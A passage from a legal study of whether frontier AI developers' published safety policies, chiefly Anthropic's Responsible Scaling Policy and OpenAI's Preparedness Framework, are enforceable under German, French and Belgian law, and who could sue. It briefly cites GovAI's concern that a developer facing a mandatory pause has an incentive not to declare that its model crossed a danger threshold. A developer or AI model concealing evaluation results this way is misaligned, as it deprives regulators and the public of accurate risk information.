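Belgium is the most favourable of these systems for a claimant, who can point to a general rule in the civil code, several decisions of the country's highest court, and a recent case in which judges ordered a promisor to perform. Scotland comes close, and its judges may give less weight to what the developer privately intended. The consumer association would have a better claim on the promise in Belgium than in France, but it would still have to persuade the judge that the developer meant to bind itself and that the association can enforce the promise.

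## Does the wording of a safety policy show an intention to be bound?

Even where a pledge needs no acceptance, it binds the developer only if the developer meant to take on a legal duty. The main evidence of that intention is the text of the policy, and safety policies mix firm promises with forecasts, hopes and reservations.

### How German and French judges read a declaration

§ 133 BGB requires judges to look for the real intention behind a declaration rather than cling to its literal wording. § 157 requires them to interpret contracts in line with good faith, taking common practice into account. German courts have combined the two into a test under which a declaration means what a reasonable person in the addressee's position would have understood, given what that person could know. When a company addresses the public, that person is an average reader who has seen the website but not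 the internal emails. A company's secret intention not to be bound does not invalidate its declaration (§ 116).

The Federal Court of Justice applied this test broadly in 1984. A savings bank had written to a customer's creditor that it had guaranteed the customer's debt. No such guarantee existed, but the bank's staff believed one did and meant only to report it. The court held that the letter could itself be a binding declaration, because a careful bank would have realised that the creditor would read it as one.

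A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim by proving that the people who drafted its policy never thought about the law. But the bank's letter named a well-known legal transaction and went to a single creditor. Someone who reads a safety policy on a website has less reason to think it creates enforceable rights.

When nobody has paid for a promise, German judges also consider the circumstances in which it was made. In a 1956 case about a haulier who had lent a driver to another firm, the Federal Court of Justice considered what was at stake for the recipient, the promisor's own interest and the risks involved. It took a similar approach in 1974 to a dispute among five people who played the lottery together. The member who was supposed to enter the agreed numbers failed to do so, which cost the group more than 10,000 marks. The others sued and lost. The court thought none of them would have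 accepted such a liability if they had discussed it beforehand, because a missed jackpot could ruin the person responsible.

A biological weapon could kill a great many people, and such high stakes favour someone who relies on a safety pledge. The lottery case helps the developer, which can argue that no company would knowingly accept unlimited liability to the whole world. This argument is much stronger against a claim for damages after a disaster than against a request to hold back one model until its filters are ready. Developers sometimes accept a delay without a lawsuit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model so that it could strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

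Under article 1188 of the French Code civil, judges interpret a contract according to the parties' common intention. If they cannot find one, they ask what a reasonable person in the same situation would have understood. A public pledge has no second party who could share the developer's intention, so a judge who applied this rule to a pledge would probably soon ask what a reasonable person would have understood.

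If doubt remains, article 1190 requires judges to interpret a negotiated contract in the debtor's favour and a standard-form contract against the party that proposed it. It is unclear which rule suits a unilateral promise. The claimant can point out that the developer chose every word and that no reader could negotiate. The developer can reply that it volunteered a promise rather than imposing terms on a customer, so judges should resolve the doubt in its favour, as Belgian judges would.

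### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It is much less firm about pausing than version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the thresholds in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from 15 April 2025. Mistral, the best-known French developer, was not among the twelve companies whose policies METR counted in December 2025.

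| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm clause | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two defined scenarios | "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" |
| Revision | New text published "before any changes take effect" | New text published "prior to or on its effective date" | "We are constantly refining our practices" |
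| Reservation | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its advice to the industry | Safeguards for each risk level appear as "guidelines" |

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of protections against the theft of model weights, mainly by non-state attackers.

In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic says it "will publish" a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but that it "will work toward" regular outside review of those reports. It describes the goals in a separate safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". These distinctions protect the company from claims based on the softer statements, but they make it harder to argue that the firmer ones are not binding. Since Anthropic labels some statements as goals, it presumably means something more when it says "we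 will". A reader who learns that the roadmap contains no hard commitments could also reasonably conclude that the policy itself contains some.

The introduction to OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "We won't deploy", while a later passage uses "We do not deploy". Together, these phrases look more like a promise about the future than a description of current practice. The framework is less firm about models that reach its "Critical" level, which is above "High" and covers qualitatively new threats. The listed response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But this instruction appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and lawyers do not usually describe a duty as a guideline.

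Precision matters because people who intend to be bound normally specify what they owe. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks is imprecise, as is Anthropic's requirement, in one scenario, of a "strong argument" that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic used to attach lists of controls to its future safety levels, but explained in version 3.4 of its policy that it had found this "overly rigid". Dropping the lists may be good risk management, but it leaves a court with less to enforce.

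One part of version 3.4 is more definite. Anthropic wrote that it would "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. These include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. An expert could check this by comparing a new filter with the old one. But the passage is in a column headed "our plan as a company", and Anthropic added that it could not guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic could still be promising to maintain the filters without promising that nobody will get round them.

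It also helps a claimant if the promisor had particular people in mind. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as an internal procedure, a way to inform the public about its "plans and commitments", and a model for other companies. Only the second purpose involves the public. In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed some people directly. It undertook not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation. These are among the clearest promises in the document, and they resemble the employers' undertakings that French courts enforce.

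### Do the disclaimers matter?

The passages quoted here from the two policies include no explicit statement such as "this document creates no legal rights". Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", but "voluntary" does not exclude a legal duty, because every unilateral undertaking is made voluntarily. A better argument for the developer is that the AI industry usually uses "voluntary" to mean "not enforceable in court".

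Anthropic's chief executive described the company's commitments ambiguously in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. This wording closely fits the French legal concept of a unilateral undertaking. But Amodei also called the company's latest measures first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time", which suggests that it did not yet regard them as formal commitments.

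Both companies also set out their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic deals with California's rules in a separate compliance framework. A developer could argue that a reader who sees one document for legal obligations will not look for more of them in the safety policy. But the companies may simply have separated the duties legislators imposed from those they took on voluntarily, and voluntary duties can also be legally binding, as contracts are.

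The company's control over what its policy means is more damaging to a claimant. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Under version 2.2, the company resolved unintentional ambiguities as that officer or the chief executive judged best. People who give outsiders an enforceable right do not usually keep the power to decide what it covers. A court would not have to defer to the officer, but it could treat the arrangement as a sign that Anthropic was writing internal rules.

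The commercial benefit of a policy, by contrast, is evidence of an intention to be bound. Amodei said that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asked them to give this reason to the companies they had turned down. He wanted to push competitors to copy good practices, and added that customers sometimes have a similar effect. His account also confirms that a reputation for safety brings the company staff and business. Germany's 1956 test takes the promisor's own interest into account, and the Paris financial committee thought French judges could do the same. A developer that gains from having its promises believed therefore has a weaker claim that it was merely being generous.

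### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company said that if the safeguards were late, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of one that it could not secure. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as the one that needed the missing security, until that security was ready.

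A footnote qualified all this. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay development in two situations, and only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

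- Anthropic is clearly ahead, and has not yet made a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- All the competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

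Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had been slow to act, and Anthropic thought a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

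Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI point out another problem with the old policy. A company that faces a pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to declare that the model has crossed it. Legal enforcement would strengthen this incentive if the developer still ran the tests and judged the results, because admitting to a dangerous capability could then lead to a court order as well as a delay.

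Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite as better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice. But they wrote that the company had given the impression that its commitment to pause was binding, and had failed to correct it. This helps a claimant relying on the old text, because German judges ask how readers could reasonably understand it. It is not decisive, because Williams and Freund may have meant that Anthropic would keep its word, not that a court could make it do so. A reasonable reader of a long policy would also be expected to notice an important footnote, and article 1189 of the French Civil Code requires judges to read the clauses of a contract together.

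The six-week delay in November 2026 does not revive the old commitment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training, which the old clause covered. But in April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it. A judge who treated a cautious decision as proof of a legal duty would give other developers a reason to avoid such decisions.

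### Does a right to revise empty the promise?

Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A developer could argue that a policy it can rewrite so easily is not a promise. In France, it would rely on article 1304-2, the rule against conditions that the debtor alone controls.

Someone who says "I will pay you €100 if I feel like it" has not given up any freedom, so there is nothing to enforce. French law does accept conditions like the one in "I will pay you €100 if I sell my flat". The speaker decides whether to put the flat on the market, but a sale also requires a buyer, and the seller has to part with the flat.

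The first sentence of the sample clause passes this test. The duty to hold back a model depends on whether the model reaches the threshold and whether the filters are in place. The developer influences both, but it cannot change a test result or finish a filter just by deciding to.

The statement "We may revise this policy" is a harder case. Article 1304 distinguishes suspensive conditions, which must occur before a duty takes effect, from resolutory conditions, which end an existing duty. A power to revise works more like a resolutory condition. French lawyers have traditionally applied the ban in article 1304-2 to suspensive conditions, because someone who can end a duty still has to perform it until then. The article's wording does not make this distinction, so the developer could argue that the ban covers both.

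The claimant has a better answer in the rules on how long contracts last. Article 1210 prohibits perpetual commitments. Under article 1211, either party can end a contract with no fixed term by giving the agreed notice or, if there is none, reasonable notice. Since this right exists even when the contract doesn't mention it, it would be strange if a promise became void because its author wrote a similar right into the text.

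Article 1211 could even improve the claimant's position. The sample clause does not specify a notice period, so a judge applying the contract rules might require reasonable notice. The developer could then still weaken its policy, but not immediately before releasing the model.

A claimant would stretch article 1170 too far by asking a judge to use it to strike out "We may revise this policy" and enforce the rest. Under that article, a clause does not count if it deprives the debtor's essential obligation of its substance. The rule grew out of disputes with businesses, such as couriers, that took a customer's money and then limited their liability for failing to do the job. The developer's readers paid nothing for its promise, and the developer never offered them that promise without reserving the right to revise it.

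Some of Anthropic's current promises raise a different problem, because they depend on its own opinion. If it is clearly ahead, it promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A belief differs from a wish because a company cannot honestly stop believing that it is ahead just because a delay has become expensive, and a judge could compare the claimed belief with the evidence. The clause is therefore probably valid under article 1304-2, but an outsider would find a breach very hard to prove.

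In Germany, a developer's power to revise its policy matters mainly as evidence of whether it intended to be bound. That power does not settle the question, because a promise of reward can be binding even though it is revocable (§ 658 BGB). A customer whose contract includes the policy may have more protection. Under § 308 no. 4 BGB, a business whose standard terms let it change what it has promised can do so only if the change is reasonable for the customer.

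### Changing a policy and breaking it

The developer in the sample case released its model without first revising its policy. A claimant can therefore accept that the developer was free to change its promise and still argue that it broke the promise in force at the time of release.

The argument is stronger when the company has set out how it will change the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic then publishes the new version and records the changes. A manager who ignored the policy would have followed none of these steps.

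In one case, too minor for anyone to sue over, Anthropic clearly distinguished between breaking a rule in its safety policy and changing it. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. It described this and a few other lapses as falling short of "the full letter" of the requirements, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. The new interval applied to later evaluations, but the earlier round was still late.

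OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to classify. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework called for a halt at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also paused, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest security controls.

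At the same time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI was free to continue if the controls it introduced were the safeguards that the framework required. It could also argue that a model that "may" meet a threshold has not yet reached it. If both arguments failed, the plan to write a new framework would not help, because the old one remained in force until OpenAI replaced it. A judge would first have to find that a column of "guidelines" was binding, and would then need a lot of technical evidence to decide the case.

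Developers can also write exceptions into the policy so that they don't have to revise it. Anthropic's old footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards because of a reckless competitor, provided that it also acknowledged the risk and lobbied for regulation. Version 3.4 has a broader exception for the safeguards that Anthropic describes in its risk reports. The company will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so a departure is consistent with the policy as long as Anthropic reports it.

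The distinction between changing and breaking a policy has practical effects, even if it can look like a formality because the developer could publish a weaker version on the morning of a release. Having to announce a lower standard first gives the developer's staff, customers and regulators a chance to object, and some companies would rather finish the filters than make that announcement. French courts already insist on a similar formality when employers withdraw a promised bonus.

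### Two ways to rewrite the sample clause

The sample clause has a firm verb and a precise condition, but it does not identify a promisee or mention legal effect. A developer that wanted to be bound could fill those gaps:

> We undertake to every customer with a paid subscription in the European Union that we will not release a model that reaches our High threshold for biological risk until an independent auditor has confirmed that the filters and controls in Annex 1 are in place. This undertaking is legally binding without acceptance. We may change it by publishing the new text 90 days in advance.

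This version would very probably show the necessary intention in any of the countries discussed. "We undertake" expresses an obligation, the subscribers know that the promise is for them, and the auditor makes one important decision instead of the developer. The notice period lets the developer revise the policy, but not on the day of release. However, intention is not enough everywhere. A German subscriber would still need a contract, though her claim to have accepted this promise would be far more convincing than with the original.

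A developer that wanted to keep its freedom could write this instead:

> We aim not to release models that pose serious biological risks until we believe appropriate safeguards are in place. This policy describes our current approach and creates no legal obligations to anyone. We may change it or depart from it at any time.

A French judge could disregard the disclaimer, as the Cour de cassation did with the "exclusively moral" undertaking in 2007, but would still find little to enforce. Camaïeu had made a definite promise to a particular competitor, whereas this developer has only stated an aim that depends on its own belief about what is appropriate. The claimant's best answer to the amendment clause would be that the developer must follow its policy until it revises it. That argument fails here because, with the words "or depart from it", the developer has reserved the right to ignore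 the policy without revising it first.

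## Who could sue on the pledge, and what could a court order?

If a court accepts the sample clause as binding, it must still decide to whom the developer owes the restraint and what it can usefully order once the model has been released.

### An obligation needs a creditor

In civil-law systems, an obligation ties a debtor, who must do something (not necessarily pay money), to a creditor, who can demand it. The French Ministry of Justice's English version of the Code civil uses "creditor" for anyone who holds the right under an obligation, and § 241 BGB also describes obligations in terms of a creditor and a debtor. The creditor decides whether to sue, can settle or grant more time, and suffers the loss that damages compensate, so nobody can enforce a promise that has no creditor.

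The law can accommodate creditors who have not yet been identified. A life insurance policy can benefit "my children", including those born after the parent signs it. A French justice minister, answering a question in the Assemblée nationale, called the choice of beneficiary a fundamental element of such a policy. However, the minister added that the choice can be indirect if the person's identity is clear when the condition for payment is met.

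The sample clause does not identify any particular reader as the creditor, which was the main weakness of the French claim. The user in Berlin could correctly reply that "everyone" is a clear group and that she belongs to it, but a right held by everyone would be unworkable. Anyone could sue, a settlement with one person would not bind the others, and nobody could release the developer from its promise on everyone's behalf.

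Duties owed to everyone, such as the duty not to drive dangerously, usually come from regulation, criminal law or tort, and either the state enforces them or a victim sues after an injury. Beckers (2014), in *Taking corporate codes seriously*, proposed a similar division for company codes of conduct in England and Germany. People who deal with the company in the market could enforce its code as a promise. The company would owe the anonymous public only a duty of care, and would have to compensate those harmed by a breach. These were proposed reforms, but the division is a fairly good guide to how different claimants would fare today.

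A duty may also be owed to someone other than the people harmed by its breach. Weller, Hübner and Kaller, in *Private International Law for Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe a Munich judgment that ordered a Siemens director to pay the company damages for failing to supervise a foreign subsidiary involved in corruption. The director owed that duty to Siemens, so outsiders could not have claimed damages for its breach. Directors who ignored an AI developer's safety policy might likewise be liable to the developer, but not to the user in Berlin.

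### A paying user

A subscriber has the best claim if the policy is part of her contract or is addressed to subscribers. A German court will hear anyone who asserts a right of her own, and someone who asks for performance she is owed does not have to show that she has lost money. French procedure requires a legitimate interest in the outcome, which judges normally expect to be personal, and someone who asks for what she was promised has such an interest.

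If the policy is only on the developer's website, a claimant would probably lose, in Germany because there is no contract and in France because the promise isn't made to a definite person.

The developer might add that some of its customers do not want more caution. Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reported a lawsuit against four AI companies that had publicly agreed to slow down for safety. The plaintiffs called the agreement an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers. One subscriber's right does not depend on what other subscribers prefer, but a judge deciding whether to withdraw a popular model would certainly hear about those preferences.

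### A person harmed by the model

Suppose a criminal uses the model to make a toxin and poisons a stranger. The victim can sue in tort without being anyone's creditor. In both countries she has to show a wrongful act, an injury and a causal link between them.

French law makes the wrongful act easy to show. Bootshop, a company, ran a business in rented premises under an arrangement with the tenant, Myr'ho. It had no contract with the landlord but sued over the landlord's breach of the lease. The landlord objected that Bootshop had not identified any other wrong. In 2006, the Cour de cassation rejected the objection, as Viney explains in a note on the case. Someone outside a contract can therefore rely on a breach of it in tort if the breach caused them harm.

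The full court confirmed the rule on 13 January 2020, according to Rouvière (2020). If the sample clause were part of the subscribers' contracts, the victim could therefore treat its breach as the wrongful act, even though she had never subscribed. A court might use article 1100-1 to extend the rule to a unilateral undertaking.

In July 2024, the court's commercial chamber held that an outsider who sues in this way is bound by the same limits on liability as the other party to the contract. A valid cap in the developer's terms of service could therefore reduce what the victim recovers.

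In German law, breaching a contract with one person is not in itself a wrong against someone else. An outsider harmed by the breach would normally sue under § 823 BGB, which protects life, health and property, and use the safety policy as evidence of the care the developer should have taken. Some outsiders can also rely on the "contract with protective effect for third parties". They cannot demand performance, but the debtor owes them the same care it owes its customer (Vogenauer 2012, *Contract in Favour of a Third Party*). They also benefit from § 280 BGB, which requires the defendant to disprove fault, according to Leyens's chapter in Baum and colleagues.

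A patient whose hospital runs the developer's model might qualify, because the hospital clearly bought the model to use on patients. The poisoner's victim has no similar connection to any customer's contract, though the poisoner may have had an account with the developer.

### A competitor

A rival developer's interest is financial, because it might hold back its own model until the filters were ready and lose customers to the company that did not wait.

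The French rule from 2006 can cover financial loss, so the rival could argue that the breach cost it sales. It would have to show that the customers would otherwise have bought from it rather than from a third company. In Germany it would probably lose, because § 823(1) does not cover purely financial loss. Leyens's economic explanation for this reluctance is that compensation often just shifts money from one party to another. § 826 does cover financial loss, but only if the defendant intended harm and acted in a way that offends common decency. Releasing a product early to win customers would rarely meet that test.

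A competitor has a much stronger case if the promise was made to it, as it was to Nelson in the dispute with Camaïeu. The companies that signed the White House accord come closest to that position. Other rivals would have to rely on unfair competition law, which does not require a promise.

### A campaign group

In France, since a 2008 decision of the Cour de cassation, an association can sue to defend a collective interest that falls within its stated purpose, even if no statute specifically authorises the claim. The consumer association in Paris could probably sue on that basis.

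The association may get a hearing, but that does not make it a creditor. Under article 1199, outsiders cannot demand performance of a contract, so the association could at most seek compensation in tort for harm to the interests it defends. A 2017 draft reform would have let some outsiders claim in contract, and Geneviève Viney suggested in the contract law journal RDC (2019) that the draft should specify who has a legitimate interest in performance. But the draft concerned compensation for harm a breach had already caused, and the association wants to stop a release before anyone is hurt.

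Germany is stricter. A group can normally sue only to assert its own rights, not merely because it believes the public is at risk. Statutes make exceptions for certain associations, notably in consumer law. Beckers thought legislators should at least consider a similar form of collective enforcement for company codes.

The simplest solution would be for the Paris association to get a promise directly from the developer. If the developer signed an agreement with the association not to release the model before the filters were ready, the association would be the creditor and would not have to prove that the developer had made a promise to the public.

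### Pledges made to governments

Joint pledges seem to offer a way around the lack of a creditor. At Seoul in 2024, the companies dealt with governments, so a claimant could argue that the governments obtained the promise for the public's benefit. German and French law both allow two parties to give a third party a right, under § 328 BGB and article 1205 of the French Civil Code.

The law was slow to let one person obtain a promise for another's benefit. Roman law generally did not allow it, and the French code of 1804 kept that rule with narrow exceptions. Life insurance made the rule hard to defend. Vogenauer explains that in the late nineteenth century the Cour de cassation began to accept that the person who obtained the promise needed only a "moral interest" in it. A government's interest in its citizens' safety easily qualifies.

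The claimant would need to establish three things:

1. The companies and the governments made a contract, not just a political declaration.
2. They meant to give outsiders an enforceable right.
3. The outsiders are identifiable. Under article 1205, the beneficiary can be a future person but must be exactly identified, or identifiable when performance is due.

The Seoul document already makes the contract doubtful because it calls its contents voluntary commitments. But the intention to give outsiders a right is the hardest of the three to prove. Lawyers distinguish between giving someone a right and merely giving them a benefit. When a city hires a company to clear snow, everyone who walks to work benefits, but nobody thinks each of them can sue the company over an icy pavement.

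If the parties did not specify whether a third party has a right, the judge must decide under § 328(2) from the circumstances, especially the purpose of the contract, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 3. Promise of performance to a third party*. This gives the claimant her best argument, since the purpose of a safety pledge is to protect the public. Courts readily infer that a life insurance beneficiary can claim the payment, which is likewise promised solely for someone else's benefit.

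A life insurance promise would be worth little if the family could not enforce it, because the person who bought the policy is dead when the payment falls due. A government, however, is still there to put pressure on the companies, and it can legislate. The White House accord mentions turning its steps into law later, which suggests that its signatories expected enforcement through legislation rather than private lawsuits. A judge would want clear wording before concluding that a few governments and companies had given every member of the public a claim.

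Beckers would let the beneficiaries of a code use § 328 only to the extent that government regulation gives them a right. The sample clause would fail that test too, unless a statute already entitled the public to the safeguards.

If there were a contract, the governments could enforce it themselves. Article 1209 lets the party that obtained the promise demand performance for the beneficiary, and § 335 BGB normally does the same. Under article 1206, that party can revoke the beneficiary's right until the beneficiary accepts it. A French claimant who believed she had such a right should therefore write to the company to accept it before the government revokes it.

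### Orders to perform

Common-law courts normally award damages for a broken contract, while German and French courts start from performance, meaning an order to do what was promised. Wurmnest's *Contract Law* lists performance among the basic features of the German system. Beckers considered it the most suitable remedy for codes that deal with matters of public interest.

Once the model has been released, performing the pledge means suspending access until the filters and controls are ready. A developer can do this if it runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and a court order will not recover them all.

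Under Article 1221, a creditor cannot demand performance that is impossible or whose cost to a debtor "in good faith" is manifestly disproportionate to the creditor's interest. The developer would compare millions in lost revenue with a subscription of €20 a month. The user would reply that her interest is her safety, not the subscription price, and that a company which released the model despite its own test results did not act in good faith. Under § 275(2) BGB, a court makes a similar comparison and also considers whether the debtor is responsible for the difficulty.

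Courts can penalize a company that disobeys such an order. In France, the company can owe a periodic penalty, the *astreinte*, which goes to the claimant and is separate from damages. In Germany, a court can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of an order to refrain from something, or have the responsible managers detained. The fine goes to the state.

In March 2026, for example, the Amsterdam District Court issued an injunction against the AI developer xAI over its Grok model, with penalties of €100,000 a day, according to Superintelligence Europe's *No. 007* (2026). The organisation Offlimits had sued over sexual images of people who had not consented to them. xAI said it had put safeguards in place, but Offlimits produced a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, according to AI Newspaper Today's *Dutch Court Orders xAI to Stop Grok From Generating Nonconsensual Nude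 Images*. The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the measures worked.

Someone suing over a missing biological filter could hardly run the same demonstration, because success would mean obtaining dangerous instructions. She would need the developer's own records or an independent expert. The Dutch order also applied only within the Netherlands. A national order can greatly help people whose images circulate in that country, but it offers much less protection against a biological weapon, because someone could design one with the same model in another country.

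### What is a lower risk worth?

Damages are a poor remedy for breach of the sample clause, because the clause promises a lower risk. Most people would never know whether the developer had lowered their risk as promised.

Almost nobody would sue for damages before anyone is hurt, even if the breach was serious for society as a whole, because each person's loss would be tiny. As an invented example, if the missing filters raised each person's risk of death by one in ten million and a court valued a life at €5 million, each person's loss would be 50 cents. The total for a country of 80 million people would be €40 million.

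In practice she would not get the 50 cents either. Under article 1231-2, damages cover losses a creditor has incurred and gains she has missed, and a slightly higher risk normally counts as neither. French courts have awarded damages for anxiety to workers exposed to asbestos, but those workers personally faced a high risk of serious illness. A subscriber could ask for a price reduction under article 1223, but a model without filters may answer more of her questions, and the developer would argue that she had received a more useful product.

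Once someone has been hurt, the cause of the loss may still be unclear. Suppose the filters would have stopped 60 out of 100 similar attempts to make the toxin, and the victim's loss is €500,000. A German judge has to be convinced that the filters would have stopped this particular poisoner, and a 60% probability would not normally be enough, so the victim could receive nothing. A French judge can compensate the victim for the lost chance that the filters would have worked, and might award 60% of the loss, or €300,000.

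The developer would also argue that the poisoner could have used another company's model or found the method in a library. If so, the filters would have made less difference than the 60% suggests. The best evidence on this probably comes from the developer's own tests.

The software company that built its product around the pledge can prove its loss more easily because it has invoices. Article 1231-3 limits its damages to losses the developer could have foreseen at the time of the contract, unless the breach was gross or dishonest. The French Ministry of Justice's translators note that a deliberate failure to perform can count as dishonest. A release that the developer knew broke the pledge might therefore remove the limit, although article 1231-4 would still exclude indirect losses.

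A developer that wanted a credible pledge could avoid much of this by promising a fixed sum for each breach. Under article 1231-5, the creditor could claim the sum without proving the amount of her loss, though a judge could reduce it if it was manifestly excessive.

### Have European courts decided such a case?

As of early December 2026, no European court is known to have ruled on a frontier developer's safety policy, and no suit to enforce one is known to be pending. Many lower-court cases in Europe go unreported, so a small case may have been missed.

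European courts hear other claims against these companies. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics stored in its models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*. A claim in the London High Court concerns whether xAI is responsible for what its users make, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. These claimants rely on copyright or on harm from a model's output, and the Amsterdam case also concerned output. Anyone suing on a safety policy would have to argue nearly every point without a direct precedent.

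### A suit filed the next day

The developer releases its model on a Tuesday. The same day, it publishes a report stating that the model exceeds the High threshold and that two of the listed filters will follow within a month. The user in Berlin sues on Wednesday. This example assumes that a German court can hear the case under German law and that her subscription terms include the safety policy.

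An ordinary lawsuit would take far longer than a month, so she applies for an interim injunction. She has to show that she probably has the right she claims and that the matter is urgent. The developer's report proves the breach, and suing within a day shows that she considers the matter urgent. The judge may still hesitate, because suspending the model now would give her almost everything she could win at trial.

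On Thursday, the developer publishes a weaker policy. This may not help the developer, because § 308 no. 4 BGB requires the change to be reasonable for the customer. The developer might do better to end her subscription with the notice the terms require. Once the contract ends, she can no longer demand that the developer keep to it.

On these generous assumptions, she has a realistic chance of an order suspending access in Germany until the filters are ready. If her terms did not include the policy, the judge would probably reject her application. A French judge can order performance at this stage if the obligation is not seriously disputable, but an obligation based on a unilateral promise to the whole world is plainly open to serious dispute. The Paris association would have to argue instead that the court needed to prevent imminent harm.

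The user could end up worse off if she wins the injunction than if she loses. Under § 945 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, if the order turns out to have been unjustified from the start, she must compensate the developer for the loss it caused, even if she acted in good faith. Several weeks of lost revenue from a frontier model could bankrupt her.

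## Would a European court hear the case, and under which law?

The lawsuit in Berlin rested on the assumptions that a German court could hear it and that German law governed it. Neither assumption is safe when the promise comes from California. Even a court that has jurisdiction to decide the case may have to apply foreign law. The choice of law could decide the outcome, because a public promise that might bind its maker in Belgium would probably fail in California for lack of consideration.

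Most of the answers are in three EU regulations. The Brussels I bis Regulation of 2012 determines which member state's courts can hear a case. The Rome I Regulation of 2008 determines which country's law governs a contractual obligation, and the Rome II Regulation of 2007 does the same for non-contractual obligations, such as those in tort.

### Where a claimant can sue

Under article 4 of Brussels I bis, a claimant sues in the member state where the defendant is domiciled. A company is domiciled wherever it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. Where the claimant lives makes no difference, so a user in Germany or Brazil can sue an Irish company in Ireland.

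Article 7 gives claimants other options if the defendant is domiciled in the EU. In contract cases, they can sue where the defendant had to perform the obligation or, under a service contract, where it had to provide the service. In tort cases, they can sue where the harmful event happened or may happen. Because this rule covers events that have not happened yet, a claimant can go to court over a safety pledge before anyone is hurt.

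The contract rule works badly for a promise not to release something. In *Besix* (2002), companies bidding together for a public contract in Cameroon had agreed not to work with other partners, and one of them sued over a breach. The EU's Court of Justice held that the contract rule did not apply, because a promise not to do something has no single place of performance if it has no geographical limit. The claimant therefore had to sue in the defendant's home courts. The sample clause is the same kind of promise, since it requires the developer to hold back its model everywhere.

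Articles 17 and 18 are more favourable to consumers. They let a consumer sue in her local courts if she has a contract with a trader that directs its business to her country, and terms of service cannot normally take this right away before a dispute arises. A developer that sells subscriptions to Germans through a German-language website plainly directs its business there. The user in Berlin therefore has a strong reason to base her claim on a consumer contract. The leading cases on whether a one-sided promise counts as one are about prize letters.

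### Gabriel, Engler and Ilsinger

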